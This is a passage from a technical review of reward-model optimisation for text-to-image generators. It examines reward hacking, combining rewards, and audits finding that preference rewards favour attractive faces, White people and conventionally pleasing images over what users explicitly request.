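Stopping training early has a similar effect. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a model on a CLIP reward alone. After 200 steps the CLIP score was up 3.4 percent, and two human-preference scores were down by less than 0.1 percent. After 400 steps CLIP was up 7.3 percent, but the preference scores were down 2.8 and 4.4 percent. Stopping at 200 steps would have kept almost half of the CLIP gain with almost no loss in the preference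 scores. But the CLIP score kept rising throughout, so choosing when to stop would have required other measurements. A model stopped early also doesn't correspond to the tilt at any known λ, because the result depends on the path training took.

### Combining rewards and detecting disagreement

Averaging several rewards helps if their errors differ. If two rewards have errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.5 for independent errors and 0.9 for a correlation of 0.8. Errors that all the rewards share, including demographic biases, remain after averaging. Failing to penalise artifacts appears to be a shared error, since neither HPS nor the detector penalised them reliably.

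Adding rewards can also slow progress on the main task. When *GARDO* tried a weighted sum with 80 percent of the weight on text and 10 percent each on aesthetics and ImageReward, the text score rose much more slowly.

Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums also fail because prompts differ in the highest rewards they allow, while training sets one target for all of them. But the target is a constant in their loss and doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't cause the failure by itself. More plausibly, training keeps pushing for higher rewards on prompts where no real improvement is possible.

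Their method generates several images for each prompt and finds those that no other image beats on every reward. It then moves the remaining images towards the rewards of this group. They report a win rate of nearly 80 percent in human evaluations, but only 17 percent of images beat the baseline on all four rewards.

Uncertainty gates have the same weakness as averages. *GARDO* detects an undeserved reward only if its two auxiliary models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, give the image low scores. Hong and colleagues tested reward models of these kinds, which gave the clean image the higher score in only 42 and 66 percent of pairs, respectively. The gate should work well against noise and blur, but it would probably miss many distorted hands and duplicated limbs. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that better-calibrated rewards,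 whose confidence matches their accuracy more closely, reduce over-optimisation. Calibration can make a sampler rely less on a reward, but it doesn't supply the missing information about which image is better.

Held-out rewards can reveal hacking that is specific to one reward model, as when HPSv3 fell during text training. A rise in a held-out reward is weaker evidence of real improvement, because preference models share data and biases. The comparison of DNO and DAS also shows that a large gap on a held-out reward need not match people's preferences.

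People can notice errors that all the reward models share. Human evaluation sometimes confirms reward gains. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports a blind evaluation on 400 prompts in which people preferred images from the optimised model, although the evaluation comes from the team that developed the reward. Human checks are too slow and expensive to run at every training step, so developers mostly use them after choosing the reward and the penalty.

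### Human judgement as the tilt grows stronger

None of these studies measured how people's judgements change as λ rises under a sampler known to be accurate. Such an experiment would separate the reward's errors from the sampler's and show roughly how far samples can be tilted toward a given reward before people judge the images worse.

Best-of-N, which is an exact tilt by rank, comes closest. Xu and colleagues found that people usually preferred the image that ImageReward scored highest out of 64 to an ordinary one. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the base model, so this reward was still useful at that distance. But they tested only one value of N. Zhai, Singh and colleagues tried N = 30, 40 and 50 with the aesthetic reward, and GPT-4o preferred the results to ordinary images 51, 56 and 56 percent of the time. These settings span only half a nat of KL divergence,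 and the judge was a language model.

For moderate λ, researchers could run the experiment with an existing method, importance sampling. They would apply it to a large pool of ordinary images for each prompt, at several values of λ, and ask people to compare the results with unweighted draws. At large λ, where reward hacking is most likely, the pool would probably be too small, so researchers would need a steering method whose accuracy they had checked separately.

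## Audits of faces: when the reward overrides the request

Judges comparing images at different tilt strengths would notice warped hands, but probably not a bias they share with the people whose choices trained the reward. If most people rate pictures of attractive faces as better, a stronger tilt will produce more attractive faces, and the judges will approve. To find such a bias, researchers have to pick an attribute and measure how the reward depends on it.

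### How a preference changes the odds

Tilting multiplies the odds of an attribute by the average of exp(λ r) among the base model's outputs that have it, divided by the average among those that don't. If the attribute adds δ to the reward and the two groups are otherwise alike, this factor is exp(λδ).

The prompt affects the result only through the base model's odds and any bonus the reward gives for matching the prompt, so it doesn't remove this factor. Suppose a user asks for a photo of an unattractive face, and the base model complies 90 percent of the time. The reward adds 0.3 if the image matches the request and 0.8 if the face is attractive. An attractive face then gets a reward 0.5 higher than the unattractive face the user asked for.

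| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive faces, contrary to the request | 10% | 15% | 58% | 94% |

The reward overrides the request because the bonus for an attractive face (0.8) is larger than the bonus for matching the prompt (0.3). If the bonus for matching the prompt were above 0.8, the model would follow the prompt more often with tilting than without it, even though the reward would still be higher for attractive faces.

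### Attractive faces and image quality

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people's judgements of image quality contain such a preference. They asked 47 participants to rank 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but the researchers told participants that all were AI-generated. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

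The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so artifacts in the generated faces could not affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger in the group judging preference (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

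A simulated leaderboard gives some idea of the size of the effect, which the p-values don't show. Mannering and colleagues compared attractive generated faces (average rating 67.9) with less attractive real ones (34.1), using the participants' rankings to decide each match. The generated faces led by 124 Elo points, which means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry rewards in different units, so a reward fitted to these choices would score the generated faces about 0.71 higher. The tilt would then double their odds at λ = 1 and multiply them by more than a thousand at λ = 10. The pairings were deliberately extreme, so the lead on a real leaderboard would probably be smaller.

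To see whether reward models have the same bias, the researchers edited 100 faces with a network that strengthened or weakened each of 40 attributes, from "pale skin" to "wearing hat", one at a time. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation with the reward for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it came fourth (0.30), and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each image.

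An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change age or image quality. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores still correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in each of two datasets. The researchers focused on HPSv3 here because most of the other models had been trained only on generated images.

The bias can outweigh visible flaws. All four reward models scored an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth higher than an unattractive face without obvious artifacts. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, made the first from a prompt for an attractive face. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, made the second from a blurred copy and a prompt for an unattractive face. Both faces' scores appeared earlier, in the comparison of reward scales.

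### Prompts for unattractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested what happens when a sampler uses the reward, which a correlation doesn't show. They used ReNO, a method like DNO that searches for a starting noise with a high reward. They ran it for 20 steps with HPSv2.1 on 5,000 images from each of several fast generators, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A network trained on people's ratings of real photographs estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

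| | Attractiveness before | Attractiveness after | HPSv2.1 before | HPSv2.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, but the search undid this. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account when scoring an image, so a missing prompt can't explain the result. In a smaller test on PixArt-α, the search made faces more attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. In those 300 images, according to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

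ReNO maximises the reward rather than sampling from the reward-tilted distribution, so its images may be far from what the base model usually produces. HPSv2.1 scores for PixArt-α's ordinary images had a standard deviation of 0.009, and ReNO raised the average score by about seven times that. If the scores are roughly normal, the base model would produce an image scoring this high less than once in a trillion draws, and reward-tilted sampling would need a λ of about 800 to reach the same average.

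For SDXL-Turbo the gain was only about two standard deviations, which picking the best of about 30 images would also achieve. The tilt would reach this average at a λ of about 160. Its effect on attractiveness depends on how strongly attractiveness correlates with reward. The highest correlation the researchers found for HPSv2.1 on ordinary generated faces was 0.29. At that value, assuming a linear relationship, the tilt would raise attractiveness by about 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the search. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from other prompts and generators, but it suggests that the tilt would also raise attractiveness, though by less than the search did.

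Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore, and attractiveness rose over three rounds. Both methods follow the gradient of the reward, so these runs don't measure the tilt either.

### Perceived race, gender and sexualised content

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, but measured other attributes. In one experiment, they prompted for full-body photos of men and women in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. With PickScore as the reward, a classifier flagged more of the images as at least mildly sexualised or otherwise unsuitable. The flagged share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

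In another experiment, the prompts named an occupation without mentioning race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noises that gave, for example, a Black woman for the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then optimised the noise for the reward and classified the person's perceived race again. Of the images that started as non-White, 89.2 percent became White with HPS, 76.1 percent with ImageReward and 36.2 percent with CLIP. Images that started as White mostly stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39 percent of perceived women into men, whereas Mannering and colleagues found the opposite shift with HPSv2.1 and face prompts. The direction of the gender shift therefore depends on the reward, the prompt or both.

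These starting noises were unusual enough that finding them took a special search, so any further optimisation might have moved them back towards the generator's default, whatever the reward. The researchers partly tested this by minimising the reward instead, and the non-White images then kept their classification more often. So the reward influences the direction of change, but the percentages also depend on the generator and the search, and they don't show how often a tilted model would change anyone's perceived race.

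The same paper also tests the rewards without any optimiser, which is more relevant to tilting. It compares scores for sets of images that differ mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even with prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts that name an occupation, the rewards tended to favour images of the gender that makes up most of its workforce.

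Even if this last pattern is realistic, a base model usually contains such proportions already, so tilting would count them twice. Suppose 80 percent of a model's nurses are women, and the reward favours women by log 4, the log odds of that share. At λ = 1, tilting raises the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, so 94 percent of the nurses are women.

Preference datasets are one likely source of these biases. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found gender preferences and a strong imbalance in favour of White people in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic. Reward models trained on this data amplified the biases and passed them on to a video generator. Training the generator on these rewards also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more stable from frame to frame, which made the videos look smoother but the bias more persistent.

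### Editing one photograph at a time

Two images of different people always differ in more than race, so in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) compares edited versions of the same image. The edits lighten or darken the skin in small steps and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Xu applied them to 54 faces generated by SDXL and 210 real photographs, then scored every version with four models.

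On the generated faces, the LAION aesthetic predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by 26.1 degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, or about one level of the six-level Fitzpatrick classification. On real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees toward lighter skin and was not statistically significant.

The other models were less consistent. PickScore's shift towards darker skin shrank from 5.2 degrees to 3.2, HPSv2's reversed from 14.3 degrees darker to 4.3 degrees lighter, and ImageReward's was not significant on either set. An audit of generated faces alone would have given the wrong effect size for some models and the wrong direction for others.

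On real photographs, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore gave the unedited version roughly the highest score and penalised skin edits in either direction. Editing the background instead lowered scores by about as much. Xu concludes that these two models respond mainly to departures from the original picture, and calls this a fidelity preference. The name doesn't fit perfectly, because PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals.

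Xu states that these results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because lightening someone's skin leaves other cues to their perceived race unchanged. The two designs also detect different preferences, because Xu's compares each photograph only with its own edits. Suppose a reward scores every photograph highest when unedited, but scores all photographs of one group 0.5 lower than those of another. Xu's method would find no preference. Tilting compares different images, so at λ = 1 it would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring group relative to the other by 1.65.

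The result on generated faces also can't be dismissed entirely. Xu attributes it mainly to how SDXL renders different skin tones. This explanation is incomplete, because each edit left the rest of the image unchanged, and the 54 faces came from only nine combinations of scene and random seed. But even if rendering is the cause, a sampler tilts generated images, so if a generator's darker faces score higher because of how it lights them, tilting will still make them more common. Predicting the effect on a particular generator would require scoring its own unedited images.

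### Requests for unappealing pictures

The problem extends beyond faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, studied requests for images that are deliberately ugly, gloomy or badly lit, as an artist or satirist might want. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add undesirable qualities from a set of rating guidelines. For each caption, several generators made one image from the original and one from the altered version. Each reward model then scored both images against the altered version.

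The next table shows how often the image that better fitted the new prompt got the higher reward. A large vision-language model labeled which image fitted better, and its labels agreed well with people's. The last column repeats the correlations between reward and facial attractiveness.

| | Better-fitting image scored higher | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.52 |
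| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.68 |
| MPS | 71% | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.30 |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.64 |
| CLIP-L | 91% | – |
| BLIP-L | 97% | – |

BLIP and CLIP, which match images with text and have had no preference training, did best, so the prompts were not too complicated for networks of this kind. Several of the preference models started from CLIP or BLIP, which suggests that preference training made them worse at this task. The columns are not closely correlated. PickScore, for example, strongly favours attractive faces but usually identifies the requested picture, so a model can have one bias without the other.

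HPSv3 did worst, perhaps because its developers kept only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for blur, grain or harsh exposure, HPSv3 scored a clean generated image 5.9 points higher on average than a real photograph with that deliberate flaw. At λ = 1, a gap of that size would multiply the odds of the clean image relative to the photograph by 365.

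HPSv3 also tends to give negative emotions lower scores, even when the prompt asks for them. Guo, Qian and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, fearful or sad. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited picture higher than the original 19 percent of the time for anger, 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness. BLIP did so 96, 79 and 95 percent of the time.

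Generators trained on such rewards can have the same problem. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, made a better-fitting image for the unappealing prompt only about 36 percent of the time. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore made more conventionally attractive images, but its success rate did not drop significantly. Flux Krea, which its developers trained on their own taste, did best in the FLUX family. The outcome therefore depends on whose preferences developers use and how strongly they train on them.

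### When a rater's taste becomes an error

Earlier, we split the reward into utility for the person who asked and an error. The attractiveness bonus can belong to either part. Participants who ranked faces by fidelity and favoured the attractive ones were probably making a mistake by the standard they had been given. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which people assume that attractive people have other good qualities. Participants who ranked by aesthetic preference made no such mistake. They were reporting what they liked, so a reward that reproduces their choices describes their taste accurately.

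A reward trained on raters' choices becomes inaccurate when a developer applies it to someone who wants something the raters didn't like. Suppose a novelist asks for an unattractive face for a book cover. If the reward conflicts with the prompt, the prompt should count for more, because it is direct evidence of what the novelist wants, while the raters' choices are evidence of what other people liked in other pictures.

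If the prompt asks only for "a face", general taste is a reasonable guess. One objection to the position paper is that a default that pleases most people is a practical design choice. Guo, Qian and colleagues accept such a default as long as explicit requests can override it. They add that a model that keeps beautifying pictures may lead its users to think their own taste is wrong, which they call "reversed alignment". This is plausible, but they don't measure how users change.

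Preference collapse can also make a model's default output much more extreme than the preferences behind it. In the simulated leaderboard, people chose the attractive faces only about two-thirds of the time. If a base model made both kinds of face equally often, the tilt at λ = 10 would make more than 99.9 percent of its faces attractive. Each user might be content with their own picture, even though all the pictures together show a very narrow range of faces. Mannering and colleagues cite research linking idealised faces in the media to dissatisfaction with one's own appearance.

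### Changing the instructions or the reward

Asking raters to judge fidelity instead of preference reduces the bias toward attractive faces, but probably not by much. In the simulated leaderboard, the attractive generated faces led by 131 points under the aesthetic instruction and 117 under the fidelity instruction, equivalent to winning 68 and 66 percent of comparisons respectively. Scoring the images before ranking them may also have made ImageReward's annotators more careful. But a low bias on one attribute doesn't guarantee a low bias on others. ImageReward had the weakest preference for attractive faces, yet it turned most non-White faces White in the noise-optimisation experiment.

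Developers can also correct a finished reward. Mannering and colleagues add a multiple of the predicted attractiveness, usually a negative one, to the score. They choose the multiple so that the adjusted score stays close to the original but carries little information about attractiveness. They fitted the correction for each generator on 1,000 images and tested it on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. In the example at the start of this section, removing the 0.8 bonus would leave only the 0.3 for matching the prompt. At λ = 10, the share of attractive faces would then fall from 94 percent to 0.6 percent.

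The correction was tested only on the scores of ordinary images, and it may be wrong for the unusual images that a strong tilt favours. A sampler could also exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor, which matched people's labels only 81 percent of the time. Each correction handles only one attribute, which someone must first have thought to measure.

Cai and colleagues change the reward's training data instead. They build preference datasets with a chosen balance of gender and ethnicity, and report that rewards trained on them can steer a video generator towards a more equal mix. Somebody still has to choose the target mix, because preference data can't show which one is right. For a prompt that doesn't specify gender, the target could be equal shares, shares from employment statistics or the base model's own shares.

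None of these methods ensures that an explicit request takes priority over the general preference. Adding a reward for matching the prompt works only if it outweighs that preference, and DanceFlux often failed even though CLIP was one of its two rewards. A stricter method would discard images that don't meet the request, then apply the preference model to the rest. This would require a reliable test for meeting the request. BLIP's results suggest that such tests exist for some requests, though a strong tilt would also favor images that the tests wrongly accept.

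Personal rewards are meant to capture what a particular user likes instead of what the average rater likes. *Personalize at Test Time* learns how much weight each person gives to several existing rewards, and it predicted people's choices better than any one of those rewards alone. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model uses a few of a user's past choices to describe in words what the user seems to care about, and new images are then judged by those criteria. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports better predictions than HPSv3 for people not in its training data.

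But a person's taste is different from what they want on a given occasion. The novelist may prefer attractive faces in general and still need an unattractive one for the cover. A reward that has learned the novelist's taste perfectly would make the same mistake as one that has learned the average rater's taste, unless it also gives the prompt priority over taste.
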